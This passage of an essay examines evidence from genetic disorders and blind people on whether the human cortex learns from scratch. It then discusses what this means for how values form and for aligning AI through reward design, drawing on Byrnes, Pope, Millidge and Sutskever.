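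People with Williams syndrome score in the normal range on standard tests of face recognition, which made faces seem a better example of a spared module. But when Karmiloff-Smith separated the test items, they did well only on those they could solve from a single feature, such as the eyes, and scored at chance on those that required using the arrangement of the whole face. Their brains also responded in much the same way to human faces, monkey faces and cars. People can therefore get a normal score using an unusual method. Researchers dispute how unusual the method is in Williams syndrome, and Helen Tager-Flusberg and colleagues reported in 2003 that people with the syndrome do process faces as wholes.

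The most important evidence came from infants. In *Cognitive modularity and genetic disorders* (1999), Sarah Paterson, Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues compared infants with Williams syndrome and infants with Down syndrome. In the number test, the infants repeatedly saw pictures of two objects and then a picture of three. Infants with Williams syndrome looked longer at the new number, as typical infants do, but infants with Down syndrome didn't. In the language test, the two groups were equally far behind in understanding words.

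| | Infants | Adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Williams better than Down | Down better than Williams |
| Language | equally delayed | Williams better than Down |

Infants with Williams syndrome don't show the same pattern of abilities as adults with the syndrome, but they should if it spared a language module and damaged a number module. We therefore can't infer the brain's initial state from an adult's test scores. This is strong evidence against Pinker's inference.

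The difference between the infant and adult profiles in Williams syndrome is weaker evidence that the cortex learns from scratch, because an innate module could mature late. Noticing a third object is also a very different skill from arithmetic, so an infant could have a working sense of number and later struggle with sums for other reasons. If the cortex does learn from scratch, early differences in attention or timing should grow into uneven skills. Karmiloff-Smith did find unusual eye movements in infants with the syndrome, but nobody has shown that these cause the adult profile.

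*Can Developmental Disorders Reveal the Component Parts of the Human Language Faculty?*, by Michael Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith, adds that the differences between the language skills of people with these disorders are finer than genes could plausibly specify, so development must produce some of them. This is a good point about the fine differences, but genes could still specify something coarser.

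### Prader-Willi syndrome and hunger

Prader-Willi syndrome results from the loss of a group of genes on chromosome 15 that are normally active only on the copy from the father. Affected babies are limp and feed poorly. Later in childhood, most develop a hunger that eating doesn't satisfy, and families often have to lock up food. Many also have low levels of growth and sex hormones and trouble regulating their temperature. The hypothalamus controls hunger, these hormones and body temperature, so it is the likely source of these problems. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first drug for the hunger, diazoxide choline, which may work by making hunger neurons in the hypothalamus less active.

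People with the syndrome may hide food, steal money to buy it or work out where someone keeps a key. Genes can't have specified any of these plans. If the cortex learns from scratch, a faulty innate signal should change someone's values in this way, by redirecting everything they have learned towards food. But someone who believes in innate cortical content would predict the same behaviour, since hardly anyone doubts that hunger depends on the hypothalamus. The syndrome therefore supports Byrnes's account of the Steering Subsystem but doesn't test his account of the cortex.

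Prader-Willi syndrome also shows why special skills need careful interpretation. In 2002 Elisabeth Dykens reported that children with the syndrome were better at jigsaw puzzles than typical children of their age. Evolution can't have built a jigsaw module, so a genetic change can evidently produce a very specific talent indirectly, perhaps through an unusual liking for repetitive activities.

### FOXP2 and speech

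About half the members of a British family known as KE have severe trouble with speech. In 2001 geneticists traced this to a mutation in one copy of the gene FOXP2. Some early reports had described it as a grammar problem, which made the family a famous example of an innate language faculty. But affected members also struggle to make sequences of mouth movements unrelated to speech. Brain scans show differences in the caudate, which is part of the striatum, and the gene is active in the striatum and cerebellum as well as the cortex.

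The animal evidence favours the view that FOXP2 affects how the striatum and cerebellum learn, rather than supplying innate knowledge of language. If the gene supplied such knowledge, a mutation should leave other learning alone, but if it affects learning in these regions, a mutation should also impair other practised movements, even in animals without language. Mice with the KE family's mutation are slow to learn new movements, and some synapses in their striatum don't weaken as they should. In 2007 Sebastian Haesler and colleagues reduced the activity of the same gene in a striatal region of young zebra finches, and the birds later copied their tutors' songs incompletely and inaccurately.

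This is the best case here for altered learning settings. But FOXP2 also influences how neurons grow, so altered wiring may be part of the explanation. The result also concerns only one gene, and other genes could still give the cortex some innate preparation for language, which the KE family's mutation would leave intact.

### Inherited face blindness

Some people have never been able to recognize faces well, although they see normally and have had no brain injury. The condition, developmental prosopagnosia, often runs in families, but geneticists haven't identified a gene for it. People with severe cases may not recognize a close relative in an unexpected place.

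Face blindness looks more like a missing cortical module than anything in Williams syndrome does. If the cortex had an innate circuit for faces, a mutation could damage it and leave other kinds of recognition intact. Learning from scratch would more naturally predict a broader problem with any objects that look alike. In 2004 Bradley Duchaine and colleagues tested this by training a man with severe face blindness to recognize "greebles", invented objects that differ only in subtle ways. He learned as well as other people did. Many others with the condition do have trouble with objects such as cars, but his case is hard to explain as a general weakness in visual learning.

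A problem with early input could explain it. Babies with dense cataracts in both eyes can't see patterns until surgeons remove the cataracts. Daphne Maurer and colleagues found that people who had this surgery as infants, after only a few months without sight, still had trouble years later judging the spacing of facial features, though they could tell apart faces whose features themselves differed. So a brief lack of input can leave a lasting, narrow deficit. An infant might develop a similar deficit if its brainstem didn't direct its gaze to faces, or if it had poor long-range connections to the face area.

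Studies so far don't separate these explanations, because they mostly test adults who have had decades to develop differently. Researchers could instead follow newborns who have a face-blind parent. If those who later became face-blind had looked at faces less from the first days, the fault would probably lie outside the cortex. If they had looked at faces normally, but their cortex had responded abnormally to faces from the start, innate cortical content would become more plausible, though researchers would still have to rule out a fault in the wiring.

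## What follows for value formation if the hypothesis fails

Most ways the learning-from-scratch hypothesis could fail would do little to weaken the argument that genes can't refer to learned concepts. That argument depends on whether a concept's location in the brain can be predicted from the genes, and the location could be just as hard to predict even if the cortex were useful at birth.

Turner acknowledges in a footnote to *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* that inaccessibility doesn't require learning from scratch. Learning from scratch may not guarantee inaccessibility either, because the face area probably has to learn to recognize faces but still develops in a predictable place. Whether the brain learns something is therefore a separate question from whether its location is predictable from the genes.

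| | Predictable place | Unpredictable place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present before learning | the pathway for fox odour in mice | edge-tuned neurons in mouse visual cortex |
| Learned | the face area | probably the concept of death, or of your sister |

Genes can specify connections in advance only to things with a predictable place in the brain. Connecting to anything else requires a mechanism that finds the concept after it has formed, such as Byrnes's learned predictors.

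### Could genes make people care about their relatives?

Turner's list of things that genes can't detect includes thinking about your family, yet nearly everyone comes to care about them. If the cortex, striatum and cerebellum all learn from scratch, genes can still bring this about indirectly. Innate circuits in a baby's brainstem and hypothalamus respond to things like warmth, milk, touch and face-like patterns. The baby learns which people tend to be there when these occur, and its concepts of those people become connected to predictors of the innate signals, so it ends up loving whoever looks after it. This doesn't require an innate concept of relatedness, because for most of human history the people who looked after a baby were usually its relatives. It also fits the fact that adopted children love their parents.

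Research on siblings fits a similar pattern. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reported that younger siblings did more for an older brother or sister the longer the two had lived together as children. How much older siblings did for a younger one depended more on whether they had seen their mother caring for that sibling as a baby. Lieberman and colleagues attribute this to a specialized system that estimates kinship. But a general-purpose learner could also grow fond of someone over years of shared meals and games.

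Innate low-level features in the cortex would hardly change this account of how values form. Neurons tuned to edges might help a baby learn faces sooner, but edges alone don't distinguish a sister from a stranger. Genes can already connect a crude face detector in the brainstem to reward, so a second one in the cortex would add little.

An innate bias in an area of cortex would make it easier for genes to influence what people value. If a reward circuit took its input from the patch that usually becomes the face area, a child would find faces rewarding once that patch had learned to respond to them. This would include strangers' faces, so the circuit would make people sociable without making them devoted to their families. To favour relatives, it would also need some sign of familiarity. Many neurons respond less to things that have appeared often, so a circuit could in principle reward faces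 that produce a weaker response. Even then, it would favour a familiar neighbour over a brother who grew up elsewhere.

If the concept of a mother formed at the same spot in every brain, genes could connect affection to that spot before birth. Turner would then be wrong about family, even if children learned the concept entirely from experience. Nobody has found a spot that specific.

Innate circuits in the amygdala or striatum would offer another route. In mice, the cortical amygdala seems to relay the smell of a fox correctly the first time the animal encounters it. A similar pathway could make the smell of a newborn attractive to its mother, who would then learn to recognize her own baby by sight and sound. Shard theory would need little revision, because it requires innate reward circuits but not in any particular part of the brain. Byrnes would have to reclassify part of the amygdala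 as steering. The route may not be necessary, though. In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026), he points out that small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus coordinate parenting.

A bigger change would follow if the predictors started out biased. Suppose a predictor of affection began with stronger inputs from the face area than from areas that respond to tools. People would then learn to love other people more readily than tools, even if both came with the same rewards. Genes would influence values through the starting connections as well as the reward function.

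A full cognitive module would make the greatest difference. It might resemble the innate kinship system that Laurence and Margolis propose, using cues such as years spent together to give each person the child knows a kinship rating. Genes would also build the module's output, so they could connect affection to it directly, and experience would only determine who got a high rating. The inaccessibility argument would then fail for family, and it might also fail for status, cheating and other things on Turner's list that mattered to our ancestors. It would probably still hold for noticing that you are in a simulation. Shard theory might then explain how people come to want juice or a career in law, but not why they love their children.

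It would be hard to tell these possibilities apart just by watching how people treat their relatives. A child with a module that relied on years spent together to identify relatives would make the same mistakes as a child who simply grew fond of the people around it. Both would treat an adopted brother as a brother and a long-lost brother as a stranger.

### Do concepts have fixed addresses?

Turner considers one way genes might predict where a concept forms in the brain. Every brain might learn edges first, then shapes, then people as combinations of shapes, with each stage forming in a reliable position relative to the last. A genetically specified circuit could then check where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner rejects this because people born blind develop very different functional areas, so their concept of a person should be somewhere else. The circuit would check the wrong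 place, and they would lack whatever concern for others depended on it. Turner argues that because blind people do care about others, the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't an important reason why people care.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested a similar idea but rejected it in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He could see how genes might connect dopamine neurons to a smell sensor, but he knew of no good hypothesis for how evolution made people care about their standing with others, which no sensor detects. Most brain regions are in about the same place in everyone, so he speculated that genes might specify something like GPS coordinates and make people care about whatever activates the neurons there.

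Patel objected that other senses take over the visual areas in people born blind, and said he would be surprised if those people stopped wanting to be liked. Sutskever agreed and added a counterargument he considered stronger, that when some children have half their brain removed, all the usual regions end up in the remaining half.

The evidence from blind people supports this objection less than Turner and Patel assume. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind*, scanned people while they listened to stories, some about what a character believed. In adults blind from birth, thinking about beliefs activated the same regions as in sighted people, including the temporoparietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. So although visual areas take on new roles in blind people, the regions for thinking about other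 minds are apparently in the same place as in sighted people.

That experiment included only 10 blind people. *Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) combined 17 studies covering 212 people blind from an early age. The tasks included recognizing voices, feeling models of faces and listening to footsteps. A strict test found no region consistently active in both blind and sighted people, which Arioli and colleagues attribute to the small number of studies. When they pooled the two groups, they found a shared area on the right side of the brain that included the temporoparietal junction. Pooling can produce a shared area by merging neighbouring ones, so the stronger evidence is that 15 of the 17 studies individually reported some overlap. Activity in the blind volunteers was further to the left on average. The large-scale layout therefore seems to survive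 blindness, with some shifts.

Sutskever's counterargument isn't decisive either. After a large left-hemisphere stroke around birth, language develops in the mirror-image location in the right hemisphere. Genes could allow for this by specifying matching coordinates in both hemispheres.

Precision is a more serious problem for the idea of fixed coordinates. The shared area that Arioli and colleagues found is about six cubic centimetres and contains many millions of neurons. The regions that Bedny and colleagues identified respond to stories about anyone's beliefs. A circuit that monitored them might detect that you were thinking about someone's mind, but not whether that person was your sister or a stranger. Such a circuit could still make other minds interesting to think about, which would contradict Turner's claim that the genome can't specify circuitry to detect and reward thoughts about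 people.

One commenter on Turner's essay suggested how genes might locate concepts more precisely. Genes roughly determine where the brain will represent something simple, like heat on the elbow. If concepts lie at predictable distances from each other, a few known positions could determine the rest. But learning is more likely to make the similarities between concepts predictable than their physical positions. Two people might both represent "aunt" as close to "mother" and far from "hammer" while using entirely different neurons.

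MIT News also calls it an open question whether genes fix the organization of the regions for thinking about minds or whether it depends on some other kind of experience, such as language. Experience clearly affects how well people use these regions. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment*, tested whether children aged seven to ten understood that someone can hold a false belief. The 23 totally blind children scored lower than the 60 sighted ones, and the size of the gap depended on verbal ability. Whether genes or experience determine where the regions end up hardly matters for the inaccessibility argument, because if nearly everyone's experience leads to the same place, genes can still make use of it.

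### Does shard theory follow if the hypothesis is right?

A brain could learn everything from scratch without working as shard theory describes. A different learning algorithm might produce a single ranking of outcomes that applied everywhere, instead of many influences that depend on context. Pope also told Filan that prediction and reward explain most, but not all, of how values form. He thinks the distances between brain regions and the amount of noise in neurons probably influence what people come to value, because they make some patterns easier to learn than others.

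Beren Millidge, who has worked on both neuroscience and AI, draws on Byrnes's work and on shard theory but reaches a rather different conclusion. In Millidge's account, the cortex learns a world model through prediction, and the language areas learn much as a large language model does. Innate rewards for food, water and shelter dominate behaviour when people lack these things. Once people have them, these rewards become too infrequent to settle most decisions, and people fall back on asking what they *should* do. They answer using their world model, based on what their culture says and does.

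In this account, words like "justice" matter to people because they hear them together with words such as "good" and "right", which already have positive associations. The cortex comes to represent these ideas as similar, so the brain's reward system begins to treat them alike. Millidge uses this to explain why people who share one political opinion often share others. If people who agree with you on one issue keep mentioning it alongside a second view, you may start to favour that view even if the two have no logical connection. Signals from the cortex can also influence the dopamine system, which lets people reinforce habits of thinking that fit their values.

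This would explain how people can change their values by reading a book, and why they hold values that conflict. It also fits the finding that the shared environment accounts for more of the variation in social values than in most other traits. But it explains less well why people value family. A child may learn to value "family" partly because people use the word alongside "love" and "loyalty", but babies become attached to their carers before they understand any of these words, and other mammals look after their young without language. So language probably isn't the source of the attachment, though it could extend it to distant cousins or a whole nation.

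Byrnes thinks that even desires for friendship and justice come ultimately from the hypothalamus and brainstem. One of his arguments uses MuZero, an AI system that learned to play board games and video games by planning ahead. If its reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. He also appeals to Hume's law, the principle that facts about how things are cannot establish how they ought to be. A cortex that only learned to predict its inputs would learn facts but have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

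These arguments show that a learner needs some source of preferences, which Millidge doesn't deny. An innate liking for approval might be enough to make a child adopt whatever its culture admires, and Byrnes himself has proposed an innate "approval reward". Byrnes and Millidge disagree about how much of the content of values comes from the reward. Children born deaf who have little access to sign language in their early years could be a useful comparison. If Millidge is right, their values should differ from other children's much more than their innate rewards do.

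### What human development could show about AI

Pope gave Filan two reasons for studying how people form values. The modest one is that anyone who wants AI to respect human values should know what they are. The bolder one is that copying the process that produces values in people may be the best way to give an AI human values. Pope compares this to copying a painting. A photograph captures what the camera can record, but someone who paints a copy also reproduces things nobody thought to specify, like the texture of the brushstrokes. People can't list everything that matters about their values, so a similar process might preserve some of what a list would leave out.

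The comparison is most useful if people start out much as artificial networks do. If a random cortex and some simple rewards reliably produce adults who care about others, then training a random network with simple rewards might produce an AI that does too. Pope supports the comparison with evidence that brains and language models end up alike. When people and language models process the same text, a simple mathematical conversion can predict much of the activity in people's language areas from the activity in the models. It works much better with a trained model than with a random one. But this is evidence about the results of learning, and a cortex that started with innate knowledge of language could match a trained model just as well.

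Pope also points to people born blind. Evolution probably never adapted human learning to blindness, yet blind people's values are much the same as everyone else's. He takes this as evidence that people can learn morality from varied data. It is good evidence that values don't depend on vision. But a blind baby still feels warmth and touch and hears its parents' voices, so most of its innate signals work normally, whereas an AI might have none of them.

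The comparison would change if evolution had done something like pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text before developers adjust its behaviour. A kind adult might then be more like a network trained on a vast amount of social life and then adjusted slightly with praise and scolding. We could learn little from such a person's upbringing about what the same praise and scolding would do to a network that started with random weights. Today's language models do get pretraining, but on human writing, whereas evolution would have selected for whatever helped our ancestors to have descendants.

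Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. The animals in one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only the balance of inherited traits changes slightly. An AI accumulates what it learns during training, so Pope compares its training to learning within a single lifetime. This doesn't rule out evolutionary pretraining, because natural selection could favour useful starting connections over many generations without passing on anything an individual learned.

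In the later interview with Patel, Marblestone suggested that evolution did little pretraining of the cortex and instead put its knowledge into innate behaviours and many specific reward functions. Patel added that a reward function can be as short as one line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little of the genome. Like other arguments from the size of the genome, this shows only that Marblestone's view is feasible.

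Sutskever thinks how much evolution contributes depends on the skill. For vision, hearing and movement, he sees a strong case that it has given people a lot. He recalls that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, after seeing relatively little of the world. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them specifically, so he attributes people's talent for learning them to a better general method of learning. This division is sensible, but the ability to learn recent skills doesn't show that the cortex started out empty. A brain with innate knowledge of space and number could use it to learn geometry.

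Social desires are much older than mathematics, so by the same test they could easily have had innate help. Sutskever feels strongly that they are "baked in", partly because even people with serious mental or emotional problems tend to care what others think of them. But learning would also produce these desires reliably if the innate signals were well chosen.

Byrnes draws a practical conclusion in the 2026 edition of his series. If programmers give a brain-like AI the wrong reward function, he argues, it will be indifferent to human welfare. He has therefore added the design of reward functions to his list of research priorities. He gives it four stars out of five, or five when the work aims specifically at making AI safe. He puts less weight on an AI's "childhood environment", for much the same reason that he thinks parenting has little lasting effect on personality. (He does think the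 early environment matters somewhat.)

If the learning-from-scratch hypothesis fails, how far programmers could get with reward design depends on how it fails. Innate edge detectors or biased areas would pose little difficulty, since programmers could build something similar into a network's architecture. If the amygdala contains innate motivational circuits, researchers who want to copy human social instincts will have to study those circuits as well as the hypothalamus. If human kindness depends on innate modules for kinship or fairness, even a perfect copy of the human reward function might not produce it, because a learner without those modules could attach the same rewards to different concepts. If Millidge is right about language, what an AI reads may influence its values more than Byrnes expects.

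Byrnes and Pope both think the cortex learns from scratch, but they disagree about what this implies for language models. Pope thinks these models are very similar to the brain. Byrnes thinks they get their abilities overwhelmingly from imitating text, in a way that has no parallel in biology, so he doesn't extrapolate from them to brain-like AI or vice versa. Marblestone acknowledges in Asterisk that if large language models can reach general intelligence without becoming more brain-like, Byrnes's model of the brain won't be very relevant to AI safety.
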